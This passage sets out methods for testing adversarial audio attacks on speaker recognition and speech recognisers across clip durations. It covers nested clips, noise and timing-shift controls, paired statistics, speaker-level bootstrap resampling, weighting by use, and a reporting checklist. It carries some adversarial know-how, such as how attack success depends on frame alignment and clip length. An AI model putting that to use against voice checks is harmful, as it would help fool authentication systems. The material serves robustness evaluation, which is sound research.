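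Ordinary speaker recognition tests offer a model for varying duration. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run speaker recognition evaluations since 1996. Its plan for the latest one (NIST, 2024) uses enrolment segments of about 10, 30 and 60 seconds, with the shorter segments taken from inside the longer ones. The test segments contain a random amount of speech, from about 5 to 60 seconds. The *TidyVoice 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2026) gives a similar range for its test segments.

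NIST measures duration in seconds of speech, not file length, and records it for every segment. This is worth copying, because otherwise a recording full of pauses counts as a long one. The evaluation's main score is a less useful model because it doesn't separate results by duration. It averages the cost over eight groups of audio trials, defined by the speaker's gender and whether the enrolment and test recordings match in source and language. Two systems with the same score could therefore perform very differently on short speech. *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Singer, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of the amount of enrolment speech separately.

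An attack test needs the reverse of NIST's arrangement, with fixed enrolment and nested test clips. In their tests without attacks, Jung and colleagues fixed enrolment at 5 seconds and used test clips of 1, 2, 3 and 5 seconds. To nest the clips, the tester starts with recordings that contain at least 30 seconds of speech and takes a 30-second clip from each. The tester then cuts a 10-second clip from the 30-second one, and a 3-second clip from the 10-second one. The speakers and conditions then match across durations, and no recordings drop out as the duration grows, whereas some did at later starting times in the study by Xie and colleagues. The enrolment speech should come from a separate recording, or the longest clips might overlap with it.

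Taking several random 3-second crops from each recording makes the result depend less on any one unrepresentative crop. If the real system would receive only one such clip, the tester can average the outcomes within each recording so that a recording with five crops counts no more than a recording with one.

Nested clips also give testers more choice about where to insert a short perturbation. Wong and Shen inserted theirs only within the first second because their recordings varied in length, and a later insertion point could have fallen after the end of a short recording. If every recording contains 30 seconds of speech, a tester can compare insertions at the start, middle and end of the same recordings.

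A nested clip, such as 3 seconds cut from an interview, may not resemble a naturally short recording. People say a command more deliberately than the middle of a sentence, and they may hold the phone differently. A smaller set of naturally short recordings, used in addition to the nested clips, can show whether the result carries over.

The final results should exclude anyone whose voice was used to train or tune the perturbation. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026), which studies the internal features of speech recognisers, uses about half its data for training, a quarter for choosing settings and a quarter for reporting, with no speaker in more than one part. The same split would suit an attack test.

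### No attack, random noise and a shifted perturbation

The model should process each clip at least four times: clean, with the attack, with random noise of equal strength, and with a shifted perturbation. For 2,000 recordings at 3, 10 and 30 seconds, that makes 24,000 clips, or about 96 hours of audio, for each set of crop positions. All four runs should use the same padding, gain and acceptance threshold.

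The clean and noise runs separate the attack's effect from errors the model would make anyway or with any sound of the same strength. The noise run matters most for untargeted attacks, which need one at every duration because the same noise may cause more errors on short clips. It matters less for targeted attacks because, as Li and colleagues point out, random noise can't steer the model towards one chosen speaker, so it can't produce a high success rate.

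Xie and colleagues matched their white noise to the perturbation in duration and SNR. A stricter control also matches the spectrum, because a speaker model may be more sensitive to some frequencies than others. The tester can make this noise by keeping the strength of each frequency in the perturbation and randomising the phase (where each wave starts in its cycle), which removes the learned pattern. If the perturbation is a repeated tile, the noise should repeat too.

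The shifted run tests whether the attack depends on exact timing. *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples* put up to 800 samples (0.05 seconds) of silence in front of four finished adversarial recordings. DeepSpeech had transcribed each original exactly as the attacker wanted, but with the silence added, the transcripts differed from the attacker's phrase by up to 30 character edits. The effect repeated every 320 samples, the step between DeepSpeech's frames, because moving the audio by a whole step divides it into the same frames as before. For recordings built for a recogniser with 512-sample steps, the effect repeated every 512 samples.

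A shift of 320 samples would therefore have made those attacks on DeepSpeech look robust. Testers should choose shifts that are not whole multiples of the model's step, such as a third or half of a step. Shifting a tile by its full length also changes nothing.

The perturbation can be shifted by adding silence before the finished recording, which moves the speech and the perturbation together relative to the frames, or by moving only the perturbation, which also changes which speech sounds it overlaps. A universal perturbation should still work after either shift. If it doesn't, part of any fall in attack success with duration may come from the cropping.

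### How many clips a small difference needs

The tester should state whether the result describes only the clips in the test or speech in general. NIST's *New Report* on the statistics of AI benchmarks (2026) similarly separates a language model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which is more uncertain. If a model always gives the same answer to the same audio, its success rate on a fixed set of clips has no sampling error. A fall from 77% to 75% is then a real change on those clips, but judging whether other recordings would show the same fall requires statistical analysis.

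If the clips are independent and each duration has n of them, the 95% margin on the difference between two success rates near p is

1.96 · √(2p(1 − p) / n)

The table gives this margin for success rates near 75%, together with the chance that the test would detect a real fall of 2 points.

| Clips at each duration | 95% margin on the difference | Chance of detecting a 2-point fall |
|---|---|---|
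| 500 | 5.4 points | 11% |
| 2,000 | 2.7 points | 31% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 90% |

A test with 500 clips would usually miss a fall as small as the one Karimov and colleagues reported for their own perturbation, but it could detect the difference between 75% and 55%. The right number of clips therefore depends on the smallest difference that would matter to the reader.

These margins assume different recordings at each duration. Nested clips allow a more precise comparison, because the tester can look at how the result changes within each recording. Suppose 10,000 recordings give these results:

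| | Succeeds at 30 s | Fails at 30 s |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds at 3 s | 7,000 | 700 |
| Fails at 3 s | 500 | 1,800 |

The success rates are 77% and 75%. Only the 1,200 recordings with different outcomes contribute to the difference. If b is the share that succeeds only at 3 seconds and c the share that succeeds only at 30, the margin is

1.96 · √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

With b = 0.07 and c = 0.05, this is 0.7 points instead of 1.2. A paired test would need about 2,350 recordings for an 80% chance of detecting the 2-point fall, while an unpaired test would need about 7,200 at each duration. The reduction in sample size depends on how often the two outcomes agree, which the tester can estimate from a small pilot. For a conditional success rate, the pairs should include only recordings that the model gets right at both durations without the attack.

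Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same kind of comparison for two language models that answer the same questions. The comparison requires no extra testing if the tester has kept the result for every clip. Readers can't make it from a paper that reports only the two percentages.

Eight durations give 28 pairs to compare, and one of them may well differ by chance. Choosing one main comparison in advance, such as the shortest duration against the longest, avoids this problem.

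### Clips from one speaker are not independent

If a perturbation fails on one clip of a person with an unusual voice, it will probably fail on the next clip of the same person. The second clip therefore adds less information than a clip of someone new. If each speaker has m clips and the outcomes of two clips from the same speaker have a correlation of ρ, then n clips are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

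independent ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 clips from 75 speakers with a correlation of 0.05, that is about 1,300. The margin on a difference between two separate groups of this kind would be 3.3 points instead of 1.2. More clips of the same 75 people would hardly help, since the total can never be worth more than 75/0.05 = 1,500 independent clips. The same 10,000 clips from 1,000 speakers would be worth about 6,900.

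Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, simulated two speech recognisers with true word error rates of 10.0% and 9.5% on 3,000 utterances, with errors correlated within each group of 30 utterances. An ordinary 95% confidence interval should contain the true difference 95% of the time, but it did so 78% of the time with a correlation of 0.05 and only 41% of the time with a correlation of 0.4.

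Liu and Peng's remedy is to resample whole groups instead of single utterances. For a test across durations, with speakers as the groups, it works like this:

1. Draw as many speakers as the test has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Include all the clips of each speaker drawn, at every duration and in every run.
3. Recalculate the success rates and the differences between durations.
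4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

In the simulation, intervals from this method contained the true difference about 95% of the time at every correlation. On two real collections of conversations and meetings, they were about 1.5 and 2 times as wide as the ordinary ones. Those comparisons were paired, with both recognisers transcribing the same speech, so pairing alone doesn't solve the problem. Pairing cancels the part of a speaker's effect that is equal at both durations, but how much duration matters still varies between speakers. The resampling accounts for that variation without a separate correction.

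Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions increased the standard error by 10% on one reading test and tripled it on another. Miller therefore advises researchers to report the number of groups next to the number of questions. In an attack test, that means reporting the number of speakers as well as the number of clips.

Verification is more complicated, because each impostor trial involves two people, and both may appear in many other trials. Wu, Martin and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Data Dependency on Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, found that reusing the same people increased the standard error of the detection cost and made that error more variable. They also found that resampling the sets of related scores and then the scores inside them was more cautious than resampling only the sets.

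The tester also has to decide whether every clip or every speaker should count equally. This choice can change the result itself as well as its margin of error. Kafentzis and Arvaniti (2026), in *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening*, re-examined 1,246 voice recordings from 68 people with and without a lung disease. Weighting by recording instead of by person reversed the apparent age difference between the two groups. In an attack test, a few resistant speakers with hundreds of clips each could similarly lower the per-clip success rate. Reporting both per-clip and per-speaker rates would reveal this.

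### When a short test picks the wrong attack

Suppose attack A succeeds on 30% of recordings at every duration. Attack B succeeds on 60% at 3 seconds, 20% at 10 seconds and 5% at 30 seconds. A test with only 3-second clips would rank B first, with twice the success rate of A. But suppose that in real use 20% of recordings last 3 seconds, 30% last 10 seconds and 50% last 30 seconds. B's overall success rate is then

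0.2 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 20.5%

while A's is still 30%. Other summaries of the same results give different rankings.

| Summary | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 3-second clips only | 30% | 60% |
| Plain average of the three durations | 30% | 28.3% |
| Average weighted by use | 30% | 20.5% |
| Highest success rate | 30% | 60% |
| Lowest success rate | 30% | 5% |

The weighted average is the right summary if the attacker can't affect the recordings' durations. The result depends on the weights, though. If 10-second recordings stay at 30% of use, B overtakes A once 3-second recordings exceed about 37%. When success means fooling the model on a recording, the weights should be based on the number of recordings, not minutes of audio. Weighting by minutes would give the 30-second recordings 81% of the total weight and reduce B's score to 9.2%.

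If the attacker can choose the duration, the average success rate understates the risk. When a voice check accepts a 3-second clip, an attacker will use B and succeed 60% of the time. The defender's worst case is therefore the highest point on the curve. For someone who perturbs recordings to protect their privacy, the worst case is the lowest point, where the protection fails most often. A paper that reports "worst-case success" should specify which of these points it uses.

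An attacker who can't choose the duration but knows it in advance can use B at 3 seconds and A at the other durations. The weighted success rate is then 36%, higher than for either attack alone. This is a better estimate of the system's exposure than the better attack's rate alone.

The highest success rate measured across durations is also likely to be an overestimate. If the true success rate is 75% at each of eight durations and the tester uses 500 independent clips per duration, the highest of the eight results will average about 78%. Retesting the duration with the highest result on new recordings removes this bias.

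The ranking can reverse in real data too, as Jung and colleagues' results show, although their tests involved no attack. They report the equal error rate on 1-second test clips and the unweighted average over clips of 5, 3, 2 and 1 second. On VoxCeleb1-O, one way of fine-tuning a speaker model called ResNet34 lowered the 1-second rate from 4.33% to 3.96% but raised the average from 2.24% to 2.35%. The average over the other three durations must therefore have risen from about 1.5% to 1.8%. Whether the fine-tuning helped depends on how often the system receives 1-second clips.

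A paper that reports the full curve of results against duration lets readers weight the durations to match their own recordings, which they can't do from an average alone. If the curves for two attacks cross, neither attack is better at every duration, so a paper that needs to rank them should also report an average with the durations weighted for a stated use. If the attacker controls the duration, the paper should report the worst case too.

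### Warning signs

| Sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A flat curve, with long clips made by repeating short ones | No new speech in the long clips | Use recordings that are naturally long enough |
| Random noise succeeds almost as often as the attack | Clean errors, or a perturbation so loud that its pattern hardly matters | Compare with the clean run, then lower the strength |
| A sudden jump at one duration | The model's input window or the padding | Test just below and just above that duration |
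| The re-optimised attack does worse than the reused one | Too few steps | Start from the reused perturbation and add steps |
| A shift of a few milliseconds stops the attack | The perturbation fits one alignment | Train and test with random shifts |
| Fewer clips at longer durations | Short recordings have dropped out | Compare only recordings present at every duration |
| Narrow intervals from few speakers | The calculation treats clips as independent | Resample by speaker |

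### A reporting checklist

- Whether the attack reuses one perturbation or optimises a new one at each duration, with the number of training runs and optimisation steps
- The durations, in seconds of speech as well as total length, and the use they represent
- The number of recordings and speakers at each duration, and whether they are the same ones throughout
- How the tester cut or padded the clips, and where each crop starts
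- The amount of enrolment speech and the acceptance threshold, if the system has them
- The perturbation's form, length, position and strength at each duration
- The definition of success and the clean error rate at each duration
- The results with random noise and with a shifted perturbation
- The success rate at each duration and the paired differences, with intervals from resampling speakers
- The weights behind any average, and whose worst case the paper reports
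- A file with one row per clip and run, giving the speaker, recording, crop position, duration and outcome
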